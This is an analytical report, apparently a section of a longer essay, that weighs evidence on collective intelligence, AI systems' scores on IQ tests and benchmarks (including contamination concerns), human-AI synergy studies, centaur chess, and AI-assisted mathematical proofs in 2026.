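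*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added support for the factor by combining 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. How a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by the members' individual skill and the group's composition. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that three narrower abilities, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning, explain the results better than the alternatives they tried, especially in established groups. Their analysis also covers 22 studies and 1,356 groups, apparently the same ones, so it refines the theory without adding new evidence for it.

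Other psychologists doubt that the factor exists. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed data from six samples and found that the factor explained very little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants had barely tried. A few such people, by doing badly at everything, will make unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support the low-effort explanation, but they agreed that the field needed better measures.

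The most direct challenge came from Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three new studies with 312 people, members' individual IQs explained around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The equivalent figure from the 2010 correlation of 0.15 is about 2 per cent, because the share explained is the square of the correlation. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Bates and Gupta relied more on standard intelligence-test questions, where one clever member can supply the answer, than on shopping trips and shared typing. Vinge's claim is about the standard questions, so their result is the more relevant of the two, though 312 people form rather few groups.

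Rowe, Hattie and Munro review the dispute in *High-performing teams* (2024) and add a small study. They point out that the 22 studies all came from the proponents' own test programme, and that most of the published work left out of that set disagrees with them. They also report Rowe's meta-analyses from 2021, in which performance on later group tasks correlated 0.26 with the group factor and only 0.06 with the members' IQ. The IQ figure rested on five samples, and Rowe warned against drawing a conclusion from it. In the new study, 85 students in 29 groups showed two factors instead of one, and individual and group scores predicted marks for group assignments about equally well.

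Teams that meet online may be a special case. Barlow argues in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that their performance depends more on the task and on how they communicate than on how intelligent the members are. The measure of emotional skill is also in dispute. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, its photographs of eyes are often too easy for ordinary adults, so this test has a ceiling problem too.

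None of this research tests Vinge's claim directly. It compares groups with one another, whereas he compared a person using a computer with the maximum score. A factor can explain why one group of volunteers beats another without showing how many questions either would miss. Most of the participants were also ordinary people without special tools. Experts vary less in ability, so teamwork could explain more of the difference between their teams, but all of those teams might still score near the maximum.

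### Verdict by question type

Vinge's claim about "any" written test was probably false in 1993, because a hard matrix test would have been too difficult for many PhDs, even with the workstation. He was close to right about tests of vocabulary, facts and arithmetic. The claim is much stronger for a networked team with plenty of time, which would probably reach the top of the norm table on most written tests, although a few ambiguous questions could easily keep it from a perfect score. The verdicts in the table assume written questions and no time limit, except for coding, and none relies on leaked answers.

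| Question type | One PhD with an isolated 1993 workstation: every answer right? | Several experts with a web browser but no modern AI: every answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Yes, apart from ambiguous questions | Yes, with fewer slips |
| General knowledge | Nearly, with a few gaps | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| Digit span | Yes, if the PhD may type the digits | Yes, but the team adds nothing |
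| Number series | Likely on ordinary tests, unlikely on the hardest | Likely, apart from series with several defensible answers |
| Matrices | Only if the PhD could do it almost unaided | Likely on the standard Raven's, doubtful on the hardest tests |
| Similarities | Close, depending on the marking | Slightly closer, for the same reason |
| Speeded coding | No, beyond what the PhD's own hand can do | No |

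## How do AI systems score on intelligence tests without human help?

A 1993 workstation gave an expert almost no help with matrix puzzles. AI was little better as late as February 2024, when Google's Gemini Advanced tried the easiest puzzle on a public test and made up equations unrelated to the picture. In September 2026, two newer models got all 35 puzzles on the same test right, seven times in a row. Both results come from Tracking AI, a project in which the American journalist Maxim Lott gives intelligence tests to AI models, and appear in NetEase (网易), *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026).

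### Tracking AI's public test

Lott uses Mensa Norway's online *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles of increasing difficulty, a 25-minute limit and no penalty for wrong answers. Scores range from 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

Each week Lott gives the test to more than 30 models and averages each model's last seven attempts. Mensa Norway never gives a person more than 145, but Lott extrapolates the scale so that a model with one mistake gets 148 and a model with none gets 151. On the bell curve, about one person in 3,000 would score 151 or higher.

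In early 2024, the weakest model got six puzzles right, about as many as guessing would give, for a score of 64. That September, OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, got 25 right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Its successor, o3, scored 136 in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. A year later, xAI's Grok-4.20 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shared the lead at 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026*. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were the two models with perfect scores.

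Press reports of these scores often differ. Within two months, o3's reported scores were 136, 135 and 133, probably because each new attempt shifts the average. Lott also gives some models the pictures and others a written description of each puzzle, which causes more confusion. In June 2025, o3 scored 133 from descriptions but 86 from pictures, according to the blog Mr Branding (2025). Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models that month, and the top ten had all worked from text.

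The high scores of 2025 involved some human help, because the systems worked from written descriptions. A description can give away part of the answer, since whoever wrote it has already picked out the features that matter. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra scored 145 and 151 from the pictures themselves, so this is no longer a good objection to high AI scores.

Seven perfect attempts are also much better evidence than one. A test taker with a 98 per cent chance on each question would get all 245 answers right less than 1 per cent of the time. But the test uses the same 35 questions each week, so a model that has memorised the answers will get them right every time.

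### Have the models seen the answers?

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of web text, which can include discussions of online tests. If the training data include a test's questions and answers, a model may recall an answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it is similar to the leaks that ruined the Mega and Titan tests.

To rule it out, Lott created a second set of questions and kept it off the Internet. On these, o1 still beat the other models of its day by a wide margin, so memory cannot explain all of its improvement. Models score lower on the offline test than on the public one, though. In April 2025, o3 got 136 on the public test and 116 offline. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that by July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6 had scored 136 offline, the first models to pass 130. Claude 5 Fable came next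 with 130. One GPT-5.6 version, Sol, scores 145 on the public test, so the gap for OpenAI's models has shrunk from 20 points to 9.

The gap doesn't prove contamination, because the offline questions may be harder or Lott's conversion to IQ scores may be less generous for them. Giving both tests to people who had seen neither could check this. If they also scored nine points lower offline, contamination would not be needed to explain the gap. The models' mistakes are also some evidence against contamination. A model that had memorised an answer key should know the hard answers as well as the easy ones, but while nearly all the models solve the first ten public puzzles, only five solve number 35 and only two solve number 33.

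Keeping the questions secret doesn't rule out coaching, because a developer could train a model on many thousands of matrix puzzles without including any from either test. A person who practised that much would probably also score above their usual level, and the norms are meant for people who haven't.

The offline score is more informative about Vinge's claim than the public one, because a leaked answer helps with only one test and an expert with a search engine could find it without AI. GPT-5.6 scored 136, which shows that it can solve most unfamiliar puzzles of this kind but still misses some. Newer models may well do better.

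### Beyond matrix puzzles

In March 2023, a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a Wechsler test, and it scored a verbal IQ of 155. The psychologist could not give it the rest of the test because it could not see, hear or handle objects. Despite its high score, ChatGPT failed to answer a riddle asking for the name of the father of Sebastian's children.

Once models could accept images, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested six of them, all from 2024, on eleven subtests from the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Clinical psychologists marked the answers. On working memory, three models reached the ceiling of 150 and the others scored between 139 and 145. On verbal comprehension, five scored between 136 and 145, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, scored 114. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and the other five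 scored between 50 and 58, below the 1st percentile.

All six models got the maximum score of 19 on Digit Span and on general knowledge. On Picture Completion, where the test taker says what is missing from a picture, all six scored 1, three standard deviations below the human average. They scored between 13 and 15 on Similarities, which is good but well short of the maximum, perhaps because they lacked the scoring guide.

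The human norms could not measure progress at either extreme, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder set of 428 multiple-choice questions, the AIQ Benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models they tested, from oldest to newest.

| AIQ subtest | Questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
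| Algebra puzzles in words | 39 | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Matching a string of digits | 18 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing digits | 18 | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 18 | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 39 | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing patterns | 45 | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53 | 63 | 80 |

They describe similarly uneven progress in visual reasoning among OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4, but show those scores only in a graph.

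The model got perfect scores on all four digit subtests, which use long strings. The whole string stays in the model's input while it answers, so these subtests measure whether it can handle a long text without error. They hardly test its memory, just as they hardly test the memory of an expert who may type the digits.

The algebra puzzles require more reasoning. In one of the harder ones, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The model has to find what balances five rectangles. If a heart weighs 8 units, a triangle must weigh 13, a rectangle 11 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, the same as two hearts and three triangles. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one of the 39 puzzles presented in words and one of the 39 presented in pictures.

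That result doesn't fit easily with the paper's conclusion. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue that models reason much better in words than in pictures, and suspect a limitation in how developers build them. The older models fit this well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points higher on the algebra in words than in pictures, but by Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference had disappeared. The score for finding what is missing also rose by 16 points between those two models, so the limitation, whatever it was, seems to be easing.

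AI systems have not yet maxed out the pattern and missing-object questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine of AIQ's 45 patterns, although it scores 145 on Tracking AI's public test. AIQ's patterns were new and used more complicated rules, so either their difficulty or contamination of the public test could explain the difference. The researchers scaled AIQ against other models and there is no human average, so Gemini's 80 per cent on the patterns cannot be converted into an IQ.

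### Reading an IQ from a maths medal

When a model gets every question on a test right, researchers can still measure it by giving it harder contests and estimating how many people could match its result. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* (2026) does this with mathematics competitions. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and some 7,000 a year qualify for the AIME, an advanced school competition. That is about one in 600, which corresponds to an IQ of 144 on the bell curve. Six a year make the American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), or one in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170.

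In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both scored 42 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) under the official grading. An American gets a perfect score only about once every two years, or one in 8 million births. An IQ of 177 is about that rare, so the Canary Institute concludes that the systems' "Math-IQ" is at least 177.

The arithmetic is correct, but the method depends on the rules of the contest. Every country may send six students to the IMO, whatever its population. Norway has about 60,000 births a year, so one person in 10,000 gets a place on its team, which would correspond to an IQ of only 156. The same student's estimated IQ would be 14 points higher on the US team, although moving to another country shouldn't change it.

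The method also treats everyone who never entered as unable to get a perfect score. Most children never train for an olympiad, and many have never heard of one. If a hundred times as many Americans could get a perfect score with the right teaching and enough interest, the rarity would fall to one in 82,000 and the estimated IQ to 163. The bell curve is so thin at this end that being wrong by a factor of a hundred changes the IQ by only 14 points, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

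The perfect scores show that AI can match the best young mathematicians on IMO problems, but not how the systems would rank on vocabulary or picture puzzles, a limit reflected in the name "Math-IQ". The method also stops working once no human can match the result. The Canary Institute cites the 2026 disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, as a result that may already be beyond human ability.

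For that stage, it discusses a test in which the AI writes the questions. An AI would count as superhuman if it could set problems that experts with all their tools cannot solve, but whose answers they can easily check. One reader objected that such problems can be easy to construct without great intelligence, because anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask for the factors.

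### Is there such a thing as an AI's IQ?

According to the Canary Institute, Gabriel Alfour argues in the essay *There is no IQ for AI* that AI has no coherent IQ or general factor, and that imagining one distorts debates about safety. The Wechsler results from 2024 support him. GPT-4o scored 150 for working memory, 141 for verbal comprehension and 58 for perceptual reasoning. The average is 116, which is the score of a fairly bright person, but no fairly bright person has scores this uneven. The average was therefore a very poor guide to how well GPT-4o could handle pictures or lists of numbers.

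Someone also has to choose how to combine the scores. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes a website, AI IQ, that turns AI benchmark results into IQ scores with "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" and averages them across four areas of ability. The site lowers the ceiling for benchmarks that seem easy or open to contamination. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a model's IQ depend partly on the judgement of whoever drew the curves.

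The same model can also get very different scores in different set-ups. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software that lets a model keep notes as it goes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported a score of 99.9 per cent with a different connection to the model, a "Provider Adapter". An IQ score is supposed to belong to the test taker, but it is hard to say who or what the test taker is here.

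Alfour's objection to using a single score is right, at least for now. Models' abilities have become less uneven since 2024, and if that continues, an overall score may come to mean more. But Vinge's claim depends on correct answers, which can be counted separately for each test without assigning an AI an IQ.

### Which tests the machines have saturated

By 2024, models had reached the human ceiling for digit span and general knowledge, and the best models had also reached it for vocabulary and arithmetic. Models reached the ceiling on the public Mensa Norway test in 2026. Take-home tests such as the Mega would be less informative because many of their answers have been online for years.

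In July 2026, AI models had not reached the maximum score on unpublished matrix puzzles or on tasks that involve finding what is missing from a picture, though the best models were already better at the matrix puzzles than about 99 per cent of people. Performance on the Similarities subtest is harder to judge because the 2024 scores are well out of date. The comparison still does not include Block Design and Coding.

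AI systems still don't reliably get every answer right. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple everyday questions with small variations to see whether a model ever makes a mistake. The best of the 18 models tested could solve nearly every type of question at least once, but none answered every repetition correctly, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). An AI system working alone can therefore reach the top of many norm tables, but on a long test it may still miss a question that any careful adult would get right.

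## What does a human expert add to a strong AI system?

In Vinge's 1993 example, the expert had to do the reasoning that the workstation could not. An expert working with a 2026 model may be weaker than the model, at least on intelligence tests, so it is no longer obvious that the expert would improve the model's answers.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation is the team's score minus the person's score alone. Synergy is the team's score minus the score of whichever partner does better alone. Suppose an expert answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone, an AI system answers 90, and the two together answer 85. Augmentation is 85 − 70 = +15, and synergy is 85 − 90 = −5. The expert gained a lot from working with the AI, but would have scored five points higher by submitting the AI's answers unchanged.

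The team's score equals the AI's score, plus the AI errors that the team corrects, minus the correct AI answers that it changes to wrong ones. In this example, the AI scored 90 and made ten errors. If the expert corrects four of those errors but changes nine correct answers to wrong ones, the team scores 90 + 4 − 9 = 85.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which synergy was negative on one task and positive on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The team did 14 points better than people alone (augmentation) but 4 points worse than the AI alone (negative synergy). In identifying birds in pictures, with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people alone scored 81 per cent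 and the team 90. People alone did better than the AI on this task, so augmentation and synergy were both +9 points.

Synergy is impossible when the AI alone gets every answer right, because the person can only leave the answers unchanged or make them worse. Augmentation can still be very large on such a test. A weak test taker who copies the AI's answers gains more than an expert who does the same.

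### What hundreds of experiments found

A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and in total they yielded 370 comparisons, or effects. In October 2026, the same researchers released a second meta-analysis, of generative AI, which writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they rerun the analysis as new papers appear.

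| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 run of AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone (augmentation) | +0.64, from 370 effects | +0.53, from 1,955 effects |
| Team against the better partner (synergy) | −0.23, from 370 effects | −0.35, from 171 effects |

The numbers are effect sizes, which let researchers compare experiments that used different scoring. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. An effect size of 1 would be 15 points on an IQ test. On that scale, the 2024 figures equal a gain of nearly 10 points over the person alone and a loss of about 3.5 against the better partner alone, and the 2026 figures equal a gain of 8 and a loss of about 5. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.53 means the average person with AI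 outscores about 70 per cent of people without it.

In the 2024 data, synergy averaged +0.46 when people did better alone than the AI, and −0.54 when the AI did better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this explains the difference, because people who are better at a task are probably also better at judging when the advice is wrong.

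Synergy also varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose from fixed options, as on a multiple-choice intelligence test, and +0.19 when they created something, such as text or a picture. The second figure is based on only 34 effects, and the true average could be zero, but the difference between the two figures is unlikely to be due to chance.

AutoAnalysis draws on almost entirely different studies and newer AI, so it is good evidence that the general pattern has lasted. But only 171 of its 1,955 effects, about 9 per cent, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest could show augmentation but not synergy, which helps explain why so many papers report that AI "helps" without settling whether the person improves on the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the experiments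 probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

The synergy figures may also be slightly too low, because researchers compare the team with whichever partner scored higher in that experiment. When the partners are about equally good, luck helps decide which one scores higher, so the higher score tends to be a little above that partner's true level. This effect is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54.

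The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments. Some teams achieved synergy, and in AutoAnalysis these tended to be teams where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That finding is exploratory, since teams that divide the work may differ in other ways.

### Overriding right answers and accepting wrong ones

A person can lose points by rejecting a correct AI answer or by replacing their own correct answer with a wrong one from the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these detrimental overriding and detrimental adherence. Of the two, only overriding can pull the team's score below the AI's, because the AI was already wrong on the questions lost to adherence. But adherence discards correct human answers that could have put the team ahead.

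Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often people were right where a model was wrong. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and over 420 people recruited online questions on science, factual recall, long documents and the detection of deception. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the majority answer from a few people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Someone who always knew which answer to trust could therefore have raised the score to about 78 per cent.

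The best simple method Xu and colleagues tried used confidence ratings to decide when to take the human answer. It reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little indication of when it needed help.

The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. On questions where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were not experts and the model was small, so the figures would differ for someone with a PhD using a leading model, but a better model also makes fewer errors for a person to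 catch.

An expert who corrects many of an AI's errors on an intelligence test can cancel the gain by wrongly changing a few correct answers. An AI with a 98 per cent chance of answering each of the 60 questions in the standard Raven's correctly has about a 30 per cent chance of a perfect score. If an expert corrects half of its errors and changes no correct answers, the chance on each question rises to 99 per cent and the chance of a perfect score to 55 per cent. If the expert also changes one correct answer in a hundred to a wrong one, the chance of a perfect score falls back to 30 per cent. So an expert who wants a perfect score should change the AI's answer only if they can show what is wrong with it, for instance by finding a rule that fits every row of the puzzle when the AI's rule does not.

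Checking also takes effort, and people may stop doing it if the AI is nearly always right. Campagner and colleagues examined seven cases of medical AI and described a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less willing to correct it. As the AI improves, the people who must catch its remaining errors have less reason to look for them.

### Mathematical limits on combining answers

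Even a team with no bad habits may have trouble deciding whom to believe. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied teams that answer yes-or-no questions by using a fixed rule to combine the partners' stated probabilities. They assumed that each partner is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. They called a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate partner, whatever the questions, and proved that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, except when another partner is completely certain.

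Following the more confident partner can fail, though it seems like a sensible rule. Suppose an expert and an AI answer 100 questions as follows.

| Questions | Expert's confidence | AI's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | They agree and are right on all 45 |
| 45 | 60% | 60% | They agree and are right on 25 |
| 5 | 90% | 60% | They disagree and the AI is right |
| 5 | 60% | 90% | They disagree and the expert is right |

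Both partners are calibrated. Each is right on 45 of the 50 questions where it is 90 per cent confident, and on 30 of the 50 where it is 60 per cent confident, for a total of 75. But the team that follows the more confident partner gets all ten disagreements wrong and scores 70. It would have scored 80 by following the less confident partner. The team cannot tell from the partners' confidence which rule to use, because that confidence reflects how often each is right overall, not how often each is right when they disagree.

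The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean that such rules usually fail, and Peng and colleagues discuss what can make them work. If the partners' errors are independent, voting helps, as it did for the teams of experts with independent slips. But a person's errors may not be independent of an AI's, especially if the AI learned from human writing. The other remedy is to keep a record of past disagreements and learn who tends to be right about what. In the example, a record would soon show that the less confident partner is right when the two disagree.

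The exception for certainty suggests a modest but safe job for the human, who lets the AI answer everything and overrides it only when completely sure. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam showed that models still occasionally get simple everyday questions wrong, and a careful adult can be sure of the answers to such questions. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough for the guarantee, because a good AI's disagreement is a reason for doubt.

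Shared mistakes also limit what an expert can add. Suppose an expert misses 20 questions out of 100 and an AI misses 10. If the expert also misses the AI's ten, no way of choosing between their answers can score above 90, the AI's own score, so synergy is impossible. If they never miss the same question, always choosing the correct answer when they disagree would score 100. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (May 2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu proved that, under their model of confidence, synergy is impossible once the correlation between the partners' errors passes a threshold. Above it, both partners tend to be unsure when they disagree, so their confidence is little help in choosing between their answers. The formula for the threshold is an approximation that works best when both partners are only slightly better than guessing, so it does not give an exact limit for experts.

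Guo and colleagues' proof covers only rules that combine finished answers and confidence ratings. The limit doesn't apply if an expert points out a second pattern in a puzzle and the AI uses the hint to find an answer that neither had before. Peng and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap, since its rules use only probabilities, not the question or the reasons behind an answer.

### Human-computer chess teams

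Chess has the longest record of people and computers making difficult decisions together. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost all humans, Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers into tournaments. He wondered how a person might use the programs' power "to get something even better". He hoped the tournaments would encourage work on intelligence amplification (IA), just as letting computers compete had encouraged work on AI.

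In June 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer for each to consult. Their six-game match ended 3–3. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first against a field that included grandmasters. Their skill at using chess software apparently mattered more than the grandmasters' advantage at chess.

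According to Shoresh's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), the teams of those years, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. This was synergy even though the program was already much stronger than the person. Centaur players said they had learned where they were better than their program and where it was better, which is the kind of knowledge that Peng and colleagues' theorem requires.

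Comparing the moves gives a less clear result. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. A team can find the best move more often and still have a larger average error if its mistakes are more serious.

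The advantage did not last. A program playing alone won a freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best human-computer team came third. Correspondence chess gives people more time to contribute, because players have days for each move and may use computers. But 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship ended in draws, according to a summary on Slashdot. In the next championship, which began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws.

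Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, thinks the person can still matter. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he recommends studying every grandmaster game with a similar pawn structure and persisting with a human plan. He also reports that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from powerful computers, finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. If that was the reason, good hardware now matters at least as much as a good plan. A forum post, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, suggests that people may mainly help by telling the computer which lines to analyse. The computer can't examine every possible continuation, so a good hint can save a lot of time.

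That would resemble another of Vinge's 1993 suggestions, that the user should guide the program as much as the program informs the user. Yet chess at this level has a ceiling, much like an intelligence test, and draws make any such contribution hard to detect. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a person might improve a team's moves without changing a single result.

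Useful human ideas can also come from a program instead of a human player. Shoresh built a simulated team from Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves. The team had high potential for synergy, which suggests that human-style moves can still improve on those of a stronger engine. But a neural network that Shoresh trained was better than the expert at recognising when each partner had the advantage.

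Recent chess research has mostly left the question open. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 groups of studies published since 2023 and found that few had examined human-AI collaboration. They also warn that showing people play better with help does not establish synergy. In ordinary tournament games, a person probably no longer improves the best program's play. A person may still help a little in correspondence chess, but testing this would require matches between human-AI teams and the same program alone, with equal time and hardware.

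### Who does what in research?

A chess player only has to choose the next move, but a researcher has to choose a problem, find a solution and check it. An expert who adds nothing to one of these tasks may still be valuable at another. The division of work between people and AI differed across three results in mathematics and computer science from autumn 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Choosing the problem took no special insight, since mathematicians had for generations considered it one of the most important in their field. Finding the proof was more of a joint effort. Alpöge guided the approach at first,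 but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Computers did most of the checking. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take over six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have a small but essential part in this kind of checking. They must make sure that the proved statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

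Augmentation was enormous, because mathematicians without AI had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. Synergy is unknown, because a single success can't show whether Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge's early guidance, or how much longer it would have taken.

The human share was smaller in the minimum-spanning-tree result of 23 November. The problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, which researchers had sought for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was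 to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

The human contribution in such fields may become simplifying correct proofs so that other people can understand them, teach them and use their ideas elsewhere. The three authors would get almost no credit for this under a score that counts only whether the problem was solved.

In the third case, people improved the result itself. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The number of steps in the standard method grows with the square of the list's length, and many proofs in computer science assumed that no method could do substantially better. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted this assumption by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even if each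 step took no longer than before. But the saving keeps growing with the length of the list, which is enough to refute the assumption.

An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, and Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper that the two authors had simplified and strengthened it. The published result was therefore better than both the AI's first version and anything people had achieved without it. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to synergy. The comparison is still imperfect, because the AI might have strengthened its own proof if someone had asked it to and given it more time.

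None of these cases tests whether experts are better than AI systems at choosing problems, because all three problems were already famous. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, believes that people are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". King led the development of two early robot scientists and is well placed to judge, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement. It is plausible for now, partly because people decide what counts as important to them. It is also hard to test, because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

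### Do short experiments apply to research teams?

Most laboratory experiments use tasks very different from proving a theorem. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. They had almost no chance to find out when to trust the AI, whereas a mathematician who works with the same model for months has many chances to do so.

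Feedback seems to help. In studies that gave people both explanations of the AI's answers and feedback on the results, synergy averaged about +0.3, compared with −0.31 for explanations without feedback. The first figure is based on only 24 effects, and the true value could be zero. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. If feedback caused the difference, the 2024 average underestimates what experienced teams can achieve.

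Researchers also divide their work all the time, whereas in most of the experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person picked one. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than a hundred, that assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a research team might be most useful.

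Reliable checking makes an even bigger difference. Suppose an expert has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem in a given month and an AI independently has a 20 per cent chance. If Lean can recognise a correct proof from either, the chance that at least one succeeds is 24 per cent. The expert adds four percentage points and cannot spoil a proof that the AI has found. A false proof wastes only the time spent on it. In the experiments, by contrast, every wrong choice lowered the score, and people learned which answer was right too late or not at all.

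Famous proofs can mislead in the opposite direction, because people seldom hear about the attempts that failed or the weeks an expert spent steering a model toward a dead end. Three successes cannot show how often experts help or get in the way, and the negative averages from laboratory studies are a good reason not to assume that experts always help.

The laboratory results probably apply best to research in which no proof checker like Lean can settle a disagreement. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis, or a biologist who doubts its reading of an experiment, may have to decide long before the truth is known. They face the same choice as the people who judged hotel reviews, and if the AI is the better judge, they are likely to lose accuracy in the same ways.

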